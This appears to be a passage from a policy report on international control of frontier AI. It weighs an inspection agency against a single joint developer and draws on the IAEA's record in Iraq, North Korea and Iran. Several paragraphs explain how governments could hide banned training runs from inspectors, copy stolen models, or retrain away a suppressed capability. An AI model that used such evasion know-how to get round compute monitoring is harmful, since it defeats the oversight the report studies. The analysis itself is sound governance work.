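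In one respect, the United States and China are better placed to agree on controls today than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that control of nuclear weapons might have had a chance if the two powers had been roughly equal, since each could then have given up the same things, but only the United States had the bomb. Both the United States and China have companies near the frontier of AI, and Scher and colleagues estimated the gap at about six months. Most of the other differences make AI harder to control. Private companies develop it, and much of the economy already uses it. Extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. Everyone in 1946 also knew what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas AI has caused no comparable disaster.

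### The case for inspecting others

Governments give up much less to an institution that inspects others than to one that is the only developer. Under inspection, companies keep their laboratories and customers, and no country has to hand its most valuable technology to an organisation staffed largely by foreigners. The institution can begin with a modest task, such as keeping a register of large data centres, and take on harder ones as states come to trust it. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 could also have started in stages, but each stage would have required someone to surrender property.

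Inspection can also be duplicated, whereas adding a second developer would create a race. In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would check each other both directly and through a joint technical body, so the agreement could survive one incompetent or compromised team of inspectors.

If a verifier collapses, governments still have their own chips and engineers and are roughly where they were before, whereas the collapse of a sole developer would leave the most advanced AI in the world with whoever controls its buildings.

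The drawback of inspection is that countries keep the means of building dangerous AI. How much this matters depends on what the verifier allows. Under a complete halt, a government that broke the rules would have chips but would still need time to train a forbidden model. Under a lighter treaty that lets companies keep developing AI if they pass audits, several countries might own systems just short of the dangerous level. A government that expelled the auditors would then need to do very little more to build a dangerous system. The 1946 consultants feared the nuclear equivalent, in which countries had reactors full of plutonium and had only promised not to misuse it.

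An inspector must also be able to tell permitted computing from forbidden computing, even though both can run on the same chips. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's drafts. A large commercial data centre holds many times that number of chips, so a banned run could use just a small share of them.

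Measuring what the models can do is no easier. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. A limit on computation avoids this problem for a while by giving inspectors something to count. But an inspector who can see enough to rule out a secret training run might also see military work or be able to copy a company's model. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection in 1946, and Washington and Beijing are both likely to take it seriously.

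### The case for a single developer

Inspections can reassure rivals during a race, but making the institution the only developer could end the race. The dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a contest between the United States and China all grow when each side expects the other to win. If the two countries jointly owned the world's only frontier project, neither would fall behind the other by pausing it for safety work.

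A sole developer can also step in earlier than an inspector. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that auditing a finished model may be too late, because a system could become dangerous during training. Someone has to watch the whole run and be able to abort it. A verifier could post inspectors in the data centre, as Scher and colleagues propose, but the inspectors would rely on the owner's engineers to explain much of what they saw. A sole developer's staff would understand the run because they had designed it.

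The 1946 point about recruitment also applies to AI. Many of the people who best understand frontier AI would rather build it than audit it, and an institution that ran the only legal project could offer them work they could not get elsewhere. It could also offer governments a share in new medicines and other products, whereas a verifier could offer them little except reassurance.

However, a monopoly concentrates an enormous amount of power, and outsiders will ask who really controls it. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn predicted in 1946 that any international atomic authority would in practice probably be American. A Chinese official could reasonably say the same of Intelsat for AGI, since the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes.

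One project would probably also try fewer approaches to alignment than many separate groups would. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this, and suggest a network of up to ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise, though it would be somewhat less secure. Trying fewer approaches could be a serious problem, because if the single project's approach were mistaken, nobody outside it would have both the models and the permission to find out.

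Theft is a worse problem than it would have been for the Atomic Development Authority. A government that seized a uranium stockpile would have gained only that stockpile, so spreading out the plants offered some protection. A trained model is a file, and a thief could copy all of it, perhaps without the owner noticing. Giving each member state a copy would preserve the balance of power between them, but would also give spies more places to steal it from. MacAskill's proposal to encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founding members is a better answer, if engineers can make it work. It wouldn't protect the training methods, which the researchers would still know.

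### A monopoly needs inspectors too

Barnard and colleagues claimed that ownership would make inspection manageable, not unnecessary. Their Authority would have surveyed the world for uranium and kept the right to survey any region again when new knowledge made that worthwhile. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, they imagined it taking its evidence to an international court, which could ask the country concerned to let the inspectors in.

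An institution that was the only AI developer would need much the same monitoring and enforcement as one that inspected others. In the scheme that Hausenloy and colleagues describe, member states would order cloud companies to block large training runs, verify one another's enforcement and keep a directory of advanced chips. They say that no new domestic monitoring would be needed at first, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That works for developers that rent their chips, but a developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself. A government that wanted a secret project could also tell its cloud companies to keep quiet. Other members would therefore have to do the same checks as an inspecting institution.

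Ownership would also probably simplify inspection less for AI than it would have for uranium. A uranium mine owned by anyone other than the institution would have been suspicious because there were few innocent reasons to have one, but there are many innocent reasons to own ten thousand AI chips. Those chips would stay in use even if one institution had the sole right to train frontier models, so inspectors would still have to ask what each cluster was doing, which is the question the consultants wanted to avoid.

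To get the red light back, the institution would have to own every large cluster of AI chips and rent time on them to everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a similar idea, a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely while the institution monitored them. It is the closest thing in AI to leasing reactor fuel. Making this the general rule would mean transferring the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and their Chinese counterparts to an international body, and it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that before a catastrophe.

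The red light also doesn't depend on having a sole developer. Under the ISIA treaty, nobody may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, so any such run is a violation, whatever its purpose. A sole-developer system relies on the same ban to make violations clear, but exempts the developer. Its signal is clearer than under treaties that let many licensed companies train frontier models, because inspectors would then have to tell a safe frontier run from a dangerous one. The 1946 consultants had considered a complete ban and rejected it, partly because they wanted the benefits of atomic energy and partly because they thought nobody could suppress the desire to know more.

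A sole developer still has up-to-date knowledge of the field and a technical lead, both of which a pure verifier lacks. The consultants were right that an agency that builds nothing will eventually stop recognising what it is looking for, though a verifier could reduce this problem by hiring people from AI companies or running small experiments. A project that is years ahead can tolerate some cheating, because the cheats will not catch up in time. Intelsat for AGI relies heavily on such a lead, even though its plan would bring AGI sooner.

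A sole developer would have to carry out inspections as well as run a laboratory. If inspectors can't detect a secret training run in a country that wants to hide one, a legal monopoly won't hold any better than a halt would. If they can, governments still have to decide whether they want the laboratory. Governments would need the inspectorate either way, so they have a good reason to build it first.

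### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Public debate often presents the choice as one between an "IAEA for AI" and a "CERN for AI". The first label is fairly clear, but the second has been used for such different institutions that two of its supporters may want opposite things. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used it. Their aims included creating a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, setting up an international institute to test models for safety, making Europe competitive in computing power, and jointly building frontier models. Wright had already complained in 2023, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, that it was unclear whether such proposals aimed at safety or at more capable AI.

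In Brussels, "CERN for AI" usually refers to a European project, which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for an institution that would give leading researchers the resources to build AI that people can trust. The same think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* says the institution should produce world-leading models and could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single research centre to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, and worry that politicians will dilute the idea.

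Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses the phrase for a single secure project that would pool the frontier efforts, which is much closer to a sole developer. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares AI today to a world where the law or mistrust between countries prevents people from teaming up, so a single person puts up each building without the time or expertise to do it well. He says he isn't totally sure the project is the right plan.

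Only this last kind of CERN could secure the exit. The European version might do valuable research and give European governments more say in negotiations. But it would have no power over anyone else's training runs, so it would be neither a verifier nor a sole developer. If it produced world-leading models, it would be another competitor in the race.

Campaigners for international "red lines", meaning binding limits on what AI developers may do, go further and call the whole idea a distraction. They argue that the world lacks enforcement and political will, not research laboratories, and that AI companies will not merge when their leaders dislike one another so strongly. They want governments to agree on the limits first and then set up an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. The case for having inspectors before a joint laboratory is strong, for the reason already given. It is less certain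 that the limits must come before the inspectors. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the NPT opened for signature, so the agency already existed when its duties were expanded under the main treaty.

### A smaller monopoly

Some designs try to keep the advantages of both mandates. Belfield gives monitoring and development to separate institutions. MacAskill suggests a narrower monopoly than most plans for a joint project, which would bring all frontier AI development inside it. He argues in a note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that the project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. Everyone else could go on developing AI that helps society handle the danger, such as systems for forecasting or for thinking through ethical questions. Companies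 would have less to lose and might be easier to win over, and states would have less reason to race.

The idea is close to the 1946 plan, which also reserved the dangerous work for the Authority and left the rest to others. It may also share that plan's weakness. To make reactor fuel safe to lease, Barnard and colleagues relied on "denaturing", mixing in another isotope so that the fuel could still run a power station but could not readily be made into a bomb. They admitted that a determined government could reverse the process, but thought it might take two or three years to turn the material from one power reactor into a few weapons. Other scientists criticised denaturing almost at once, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it never worked as hoped.

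To denature an AI model, developers would have to make it excellent at most things but poor at AI research. Much of AI research is programming, mathematics and experiment design, which are among the skills customers most want to buy. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. Even if developers suppressed the skill, someone with a copy of the model might restore it through further training, which usually takes far less computing power than the original training. MacAskill says he is uncertain whether denaturing is technically feasible.

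It might be easier to monopolise one use of capable models than the models themselves. Governments could let companies sell models that write good code, but forbid anyone outside the project to use thousands of copies to design their successors. Automation on that scale needs many chips, which inspectors could look for. But they would still have to distinguish ten thousand agents improving an AI model from ten thousand improving a bank's software, so this narrower monopoly would need inspectors at least as skilled as those who enforce a general limit on training.

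Another note in the Forethought series proposes putting off the choice. Governments would agree now on warning thresholds, and when AI crossed one, the United States would stop frontier development for a month while it and other countries drafted treaties on how to proceed. Such a commitment would be easy to make and might be worth having. But negotiators would have one month to settle what the delegates of 1946 could not settle in six months, and they would need a way to check that everybody had stopped.

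## What can the IAEA enforce, and what happened in Iraq, North Korea and Iran?

The IAEA has been checking what states do with nuclear material for nearly 70 years, and most designs for an AI inspectorate borrow something from it. It can measure a country's uranium and announce that some is missing, but it cannot get the uranium back. When Iraq, North Korea and Iran broke their obligations to the agency, other governments decided what to do about it. They took 13 years to impose serious penalties on North Korea.

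### From a declaration to the Security Council

The IAEA's founding Statute, adopted in 1956, gives the agency no general right to inspect countries. The agency applies safeguards to projects it assists or when governments ask it to, and it must act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Most of its inspection rights come from a separate agreement with each country. The NPT requires its members to sign one covering all their peaceful nuclear material, except for the five it recognises as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

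The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, then records and reports what comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare these records with the material itself. They weigh containers, take samples, seal doors and install cameras. They aim to notice if a bomb's worth is missing while other states still have time to react. The IAEA's working figure for a bomb's worth is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. For material this dangerous, inspectors should check about once a month.

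The IAEA carries out routine inspections at agreed points in declared facilities. It normally gives between a day's and a week's notice, though it can make some visits unannounced, and it must keep inspections to the minimum necessary. A government can reject an individual inspector, and the agency must then propose another. If the government keeps refusing, the director-general can refer the matter to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors.

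If doubts remain after all this, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may go to places the state never declared. But it has to consult the state first and needs its consent to enter, even if the board declares that access is "essential and urgent" and calls on the state to grant it without delay. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, counted only two attempts at a special inspection. The first, in Romania in 1992, concerned plutonium experiments under the fallen communist regime, and the new government wanted the inspection. The second was in North Korea.

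The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997 as a supplement to the safeguards agreement, gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it also declares things such as uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site where they are already working, and can swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. They may not check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", a restriction quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, training material from PNNL, an American government laboratory. Governments can also refuse the protocol or stop applying it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied it voluntarily until February 2006, and again under the 2015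 nuclear deal until February 2021.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director-general, who passes it to the board. The board can find the state in non-compliance by a simple majority, with no veto. It can act on proof of diversion or on a finding that the IAEA is unable to verify that there was none, so a state cannot escape simply by hiding the evidence. The board must then call on the state to remedy the breach and report the non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The Statute sets no deadline for that report, and governments on the board have treated the timing as a political choice. There had been six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history up to 2022.

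The IAEA's own penalties are mild. The board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment that the agency or its members supplied. Two-thirds of the member states can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties might worry a government whose only reactor is an aid project, but they matter little to one that makes its own centrifuges. Sanctions or force have to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them, or from states acting without it.

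### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and correctly found that all the declared reactor fuel was present. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment and bomb design, some in other buildings on the same site. The secret programme had grown after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The IAEA looked for undeclared work only at declared facilities. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* traces the recognition of this flaw to the 1991 discoveries in Iraq.

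Those discoveries followed Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, required Iraq to accept the removal or destruction of anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA, helped by a new UN Special Commission, could go wherever the two bodies chose, take custody of material and oversee the destruction of equipment. Sanctions on Iraq's oil exports would continue until it complied. No ordinary safeguards agreement grants such powers, and Iraq accepted them only as a condition of the ceasefire.

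Inspections began in mid-May. In late June a team acting on American intelligence reached a military site as lorries were driving away with calutrons, electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team took photographs. Iraq admitted to several enrichment programmes in early July, and on 18 July the board made its first finding of non-compliance. In September guards held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to return documents about the bomb programme.

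The inspectors then oversaw the demolition of the main weapons buildings, and the last highly enriched uranium left Iraq in February 1994. Even with these powers, they missed a crash programme, started after Iraq invaded Kuwait, to make one bomb from the reactor fuel that the IAEA had been checking. Iraq admitted this after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995. The inspectors had been right that the fuel was there, but Iraq had hoped to use it between two inspections.

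The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002 after the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to cooperate. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators searched the country afterwards and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

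ElBaradei had told the Security Council he needed a few more months, though the evidence he already had was good. The Council never passed a new resolution authorising the war. The invasion went ahead because the United States, the state best able to enforce the IAEA's findings, trusted its own incorrect intelligence over them.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. IAEA scientists tested this claim by analysing samples. Plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The results indicated several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had evidently made more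 plutonium than it admitted, but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like stores for the missing waste. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. The board backed the request and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT. The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

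In May the Council called on North Korea to honour its obligations, with China abstaining, but attached no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect. A year later it unloaded its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's operating history, and much of the evidence was lost. The American government considered bombing the site but instead negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

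IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years. This was an achievement, but they never inspected the two suspected waste sites or monitored the uranium enrichment that North Korea had begun elsewhere. The agreement collapsed after American officials raised the enrichment programme with North Korea in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It then extracted plutonium from some 8,000 fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring.

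The board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions within five days, more than 13 years after the finding of non-compliance. North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017. In November 2026 North Korea was still expanding uranium enrichment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

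John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that under a future step-by-step deal with North Korea, IAEA inspectors would have to accept that they could not inspect the military programme's material. They would also have no general mandate to search for undeclared nuclear work. North Korea might therefore face weaker inspections as a nuclear-armed state than those it refused in 1993.

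### Iran before 2025

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz the following February, and by November 2003 the IAEA had reported that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years. This was ample evidence of a breach, but the IAEA's board delayed a finding of non-compliance because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a suspension of enrichment. The board made that finding on 24 September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its programme, and reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

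The delay may have been worth it, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of the period and let inspectors use the Additional Protocol. But neither the finding nor the early sanctions stopped the programme, which grew from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) describes how the IAEA offered Iran ways in 2008 to show, without exposing its secrets, that suspicious documents concerned ordinary military work. Iran did not provide the information. IAEA and Iranian officials began a series of ten meetings in January 2012, but the questions were still open when Iran reached a nuclear deal with six world powers in July 2015.

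The deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment and stockpile in exchange for sanctions relief. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuges, so a secret plant would have been harder to equip.

The deal included a "snapback" mechanism to prevent Russia or China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Any party to the deal could complain to the Security Council of a serious violation. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution. The mechanism would expire in October 2025.

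President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In 2021 it shut inspectors out of the centrifuge workshops and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer.

### Iran since June 2025

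A second dispute had been growing since 2019, when inspectors found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the board ruled that Iran's "many failures" to explain them amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Israel had planned the attack long before the vote, so the ruling can hardly have caused it. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing started and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

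France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in late August. The Security Council passed no resolution to prevent it, and the sanctions returned on 28 September (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The three governments based their complaint on Iran's violations of the 2015 deal, so even this penalty was not formally a response to the IAEA's June finding.

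Inspectors returned to Iran for a time. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by mid-November inspections had taken place at many undamaged facilities, according to a statement to the board by the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). But on 20 November the board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement over. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

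The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, of which inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since the attacks in February. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began in June 2025, but it could no longer establish where the uranium was, how much remained or whether enrichment had stopped. Grossi has warned that a stock of that size could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

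In late November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the previous quarter. One enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day of the non-compliance finding, and the IAEA arranged a visit for 13 June, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026), although diplomats believed it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

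Iran maintains that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. It told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further strikes, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran reasonably fears that inspectors' reports could help someone choose the next targets. Its claim that access is physically impossible is weaker, because satellite images early in 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and Grossi has said repeatedly that no technical obstacle remains.

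On 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding of non-compliance, the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The report needed its own resolution, as Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the attacks had caused any non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That might excuse some of the missing inspections after June 2025, but it cannot explain uranium traces that inspectors had already been asking about for six years when the attacks began.

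Russia and China voted against the report and said it lacked a legal basis. Both hold vetoes on the Security Council, so action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Snapback has also been less effective in practice than as designed. Russia and China do not recognise the restored sanctions, and the UN committee that should supervise them was paralysed when the report arrived, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

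### How long it took, and who acted

Iran appears twice in the table because the disputes that began in 2002 and 2019 led to separate findings.

| Case | First evidence | Finding | What followed | Who acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | May–June 1991, after about ten years of secret work | July 1991, about 2 months later | Forced disarmament, already under way | The Security Council, after a US-led coalition had won a war |
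| North Korea | Mid-1992 | April 1993, less than a year later | Broad UN sanctions in October 2006, 13½ years after the finding | The Security Council, after a nuclear test |
| Iran, secret plants | August 2002 | September 2005, 37 months later | UN sanctions in December 2006, 15 months after the finding | The Security Council |
| Iran, uranium traces | 2019 | June 2025, about 6 years later | Air strikes the next day; UN sanctions after 3½ months | Israel and the United States; then France, Germany and Britain |

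Governments caused most of the delay because they were negotiating, hoping for cooperation or protecting a friendly state. Technical work caused little of it. The IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration within months of its first inspections, and knew the essentials about Iran's hidden enrichment by late 2003. The response to Iraq was quick because Iraq had just lost a war and the UN Security Council had settled the penalties in advance.

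### Did the inspectors make a difference?

In the IAEA's favour, no state is known to have built a bomb by secretly diverting declared material while inspectors were watching it. A government that wants to cheat has to build a second, hidden programme, which costs more, takes longer and may be exposed by defectors or satellite images. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. American security guarantees, export controls and the expense of a bomb also helped keep that number down, and it is hard to say how much inspections contributed.

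The famous cases also make inspectors look less effective than they are. Historians may never hear of a government that considered building a bomb but dropped the idea for fear of being caught. The governments that went ahead anyway include the most determined ones.

Still, these governments matter most for a technology where one violator could be fatal, and inspectors alone have never stopped such a government. Iraq gave up its programme after a military defeat. Iran accepted tight limits in 2015 after years of sanctions, many of which the United States and Europe imposed without the UN. North Korea faced no war and, for a long time, no serious UN sanctions, and it built nuclear weapons.

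Inspectors did best when they had unusual access and the backing of powerful states, as in Iraq from 1991 and in Iran under the 2015 deal. The two years of attacks on Iran show, by comparison, what force achieves without inspectors. Bombing wrecked the enrichment plants known to be operating, which no inspector could have done. But it also left the world unable to locate uranium whose quantity the IAEA had been tracking until the week the war began, in most cases to a tenth of a kilogram.

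### What carries over to AI

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, compares the IAEA with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the model for MIRI's proposed agency. The OPCW can order inspections at 12 hours' notice, but it depends on the same outside enforcers as the IAEA. In 2021 it suspended Syria's membership rights for violating the chemical weapons ban, but Russia used its position on the Security Council to block stronger action. Wasil concludes that such agencies are good at establishing facts but depend on the great powers for enforcement, and that nobody should expect states to comply consistently forever.

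Wasil therefore sees an AI agreement as a way to give a joint laboratory time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, to learn how to build superintelligence safely. The nuclear record offers some support for the lowest figure. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and Iran kept its main commitments under the 2015 deal for about three. Wasil was also somewhat reassured that the Iran deal had survived America's departure in a weakened form. The deal has since collapsed entirely, so a plan that needs 30 years of cooperation looks optimistic.

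Iraq's lesson about undeclared sites applies almost directly to AI. An inspectorate that monitored only registered data centres could truthfully report every year that every registered chip was serving customers while a banned training run took place elsewhere. The original treaty needs to include the right to inspect other sites, because states can refuse an optional supplement. Governments have not fully applied this lesson even to nuclear energy. The Jerusalem Post reports that a proposed American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites.

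MIRI's later draft lets the United States and China each block a challenge inspection, so either could refuse inspectors, as North Korea did in 1993, without having to leave the treaty. But both drafts would keep one of the IAEA's better rules, that a state fails if inspectors cannot verify its compliance, because owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't account for.

Snapback could also work for AI. The treaty could cut a state off from new chips and chip-making machines 30 days after a formal complaint, unless the council voted to stop the cutoff. The state's allies would need a majority to protect it, whereas under ordinary rules they might need only one veto. The cutoff would be a stronger threat than the restored UN sanctions on Iran because few countries make the equipment. It would still fail if one of those countries refused to take part, and it would do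 little to a state that already had enough chips.

MIRI's drafts provide for strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort, but they do not solve the problem of monitoring a country after a strike. If Iran is any guide, the inspectors would leave for their own safety, the country would then keep them away from the bombed sites, and the other members would lose track of the surviving chips and models. A strike might still be right if a dangerous system were days from completion, but its planners should expect to know less about the country afterwards, possibly for years. They should also remember that accurate inspection reports did not prevent the 2003 Iraq war, which was based on bad intelligence.

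Other parts of the IAEA's record depend on the physics of uranium and plutonium. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, even in a cleaned building. Testing North Korea's samples for americium showed roughly when it had separated plutonium. An AI training run leaves computer records that the owner can delete or falsify, and nobody has a comparable test for training runs that works without the owner's help. Inspectors would have to catch the run while it was happening or rely on monitoring equipment already attached to the chips.

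Nuclear accounting works because uranium can't be copied. If Iran's 440.9 kilograms turned up and the weight matched, inspectors could be fairly confident that they had all of it. If they recovered a stolen AI model, they wouldn't know how many copies remained. Chips are closer to uranium because inspectors can count and seal them, but they can't count or seal computing that the chips have already done.

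The most serious difference may be speed. North Korea tested its first bomb 14 years after inspectors caught its false declaration, and Iran has not tested one 24 years after the exposure of Natanz. Those long intervals gave diplomats time to fail several times and start again. A thousand H100 chips could complete a training run at MIRI's legal limit in about a month. In 1993 the IAEA took 51 days to go from requesting a special inspection to finding North Korea non-compliant, and that was fast by its standards. One run at the limit would probably not be dangerous, but a state with a large hidden data centre could do many times as much computing in those 51 days.

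The hardest task for an AI agency would be inspecting the most valuable data centres in the United States and China, and the IAEA has no record of compelling either country to open a facility. Iraq, North Korea and Iran were middle-sized countries without nuclear weapons when their disputes with the IAEA began, and much stronger states wanted to restrain them. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their own facilities to open to inspectors, and their weapons programmes are off limits.

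## What powers do CERN, Intelsat and the United Nations have?

The IAEA inspects what others build and leaves punishment to governments. Governments used CERN and Intelsat to build expensive things together, but neither organization ever had to stop a dangerous rival. Although the UN Security Council can give legally binding orders to almost every country, it has no engineers of its own.

### CERN, a laboratory without secrets

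Twelve European countries founded CERN in the 1950s because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to make its results generally available. Members contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing Council. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

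This arrangement has worked very well. Governments have paid for CERN for about 70 years, through recessions and changes of ruling party, and it runs the most powerful particle collider in the world. CERN's Council can expel a member that breaks its obligations, but it has no power over outsiders and has never needed any. When the United States began building a larger collider in Texas, CERN could not forbid it, and that inability put nobody in danger. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, largely because of its cost.

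A frontier AI project could not copy much of what made CERN easy to agree on. CERN's research had little military or commercial value, so members lost almost nothing by sharing it, and its convention lets them withhold information for security reasons. Most of the scientists who use its machines are visitors from universities around the world. A project trying to keep dangerous AI away from rivals would have to hide its methods, vet its staff and turn most visitors away. An institute that only studied how to align AI could follow CERN much more closely, since alignment methods usually do more good when more developers use them.

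CERN's treatment of Russia is a test of whether such a laboratory can stay out of politics. CERN worked with Soviet physicists through much of the Cold War, including after the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. But when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks. It later decided not to renew the cooperation agreement with Russia, which ended on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow, despite Ukraine's objections.

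The independence of CERN's staff made no difference, because the decision to break with Russia belonged to the Council, which consists of governments. Both sides lost money and colleagues, but the break put nobody at risk, because Russia was never a full member and CERN publishes its results. A similar break in a joint AI project would be much more dangerous. If the United States and China were both members and went to war over Taiwan, the project might send its Chinese staff home. They would take with them detailed knowledge of the world's most advanced AI, just when their government had most reason to use it.

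### Intelsat, a monopoly under American leadership

Intelsat's technology mattered to business and to the Cold War. In 1961, soon after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite communications system. The telephone company AT&T was ready to build a network, but that network would have served mainly rich countries. According to Forethought, the American government wanted to reach developing countries before they became communist, and to get credit for it. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create the system with other nations.

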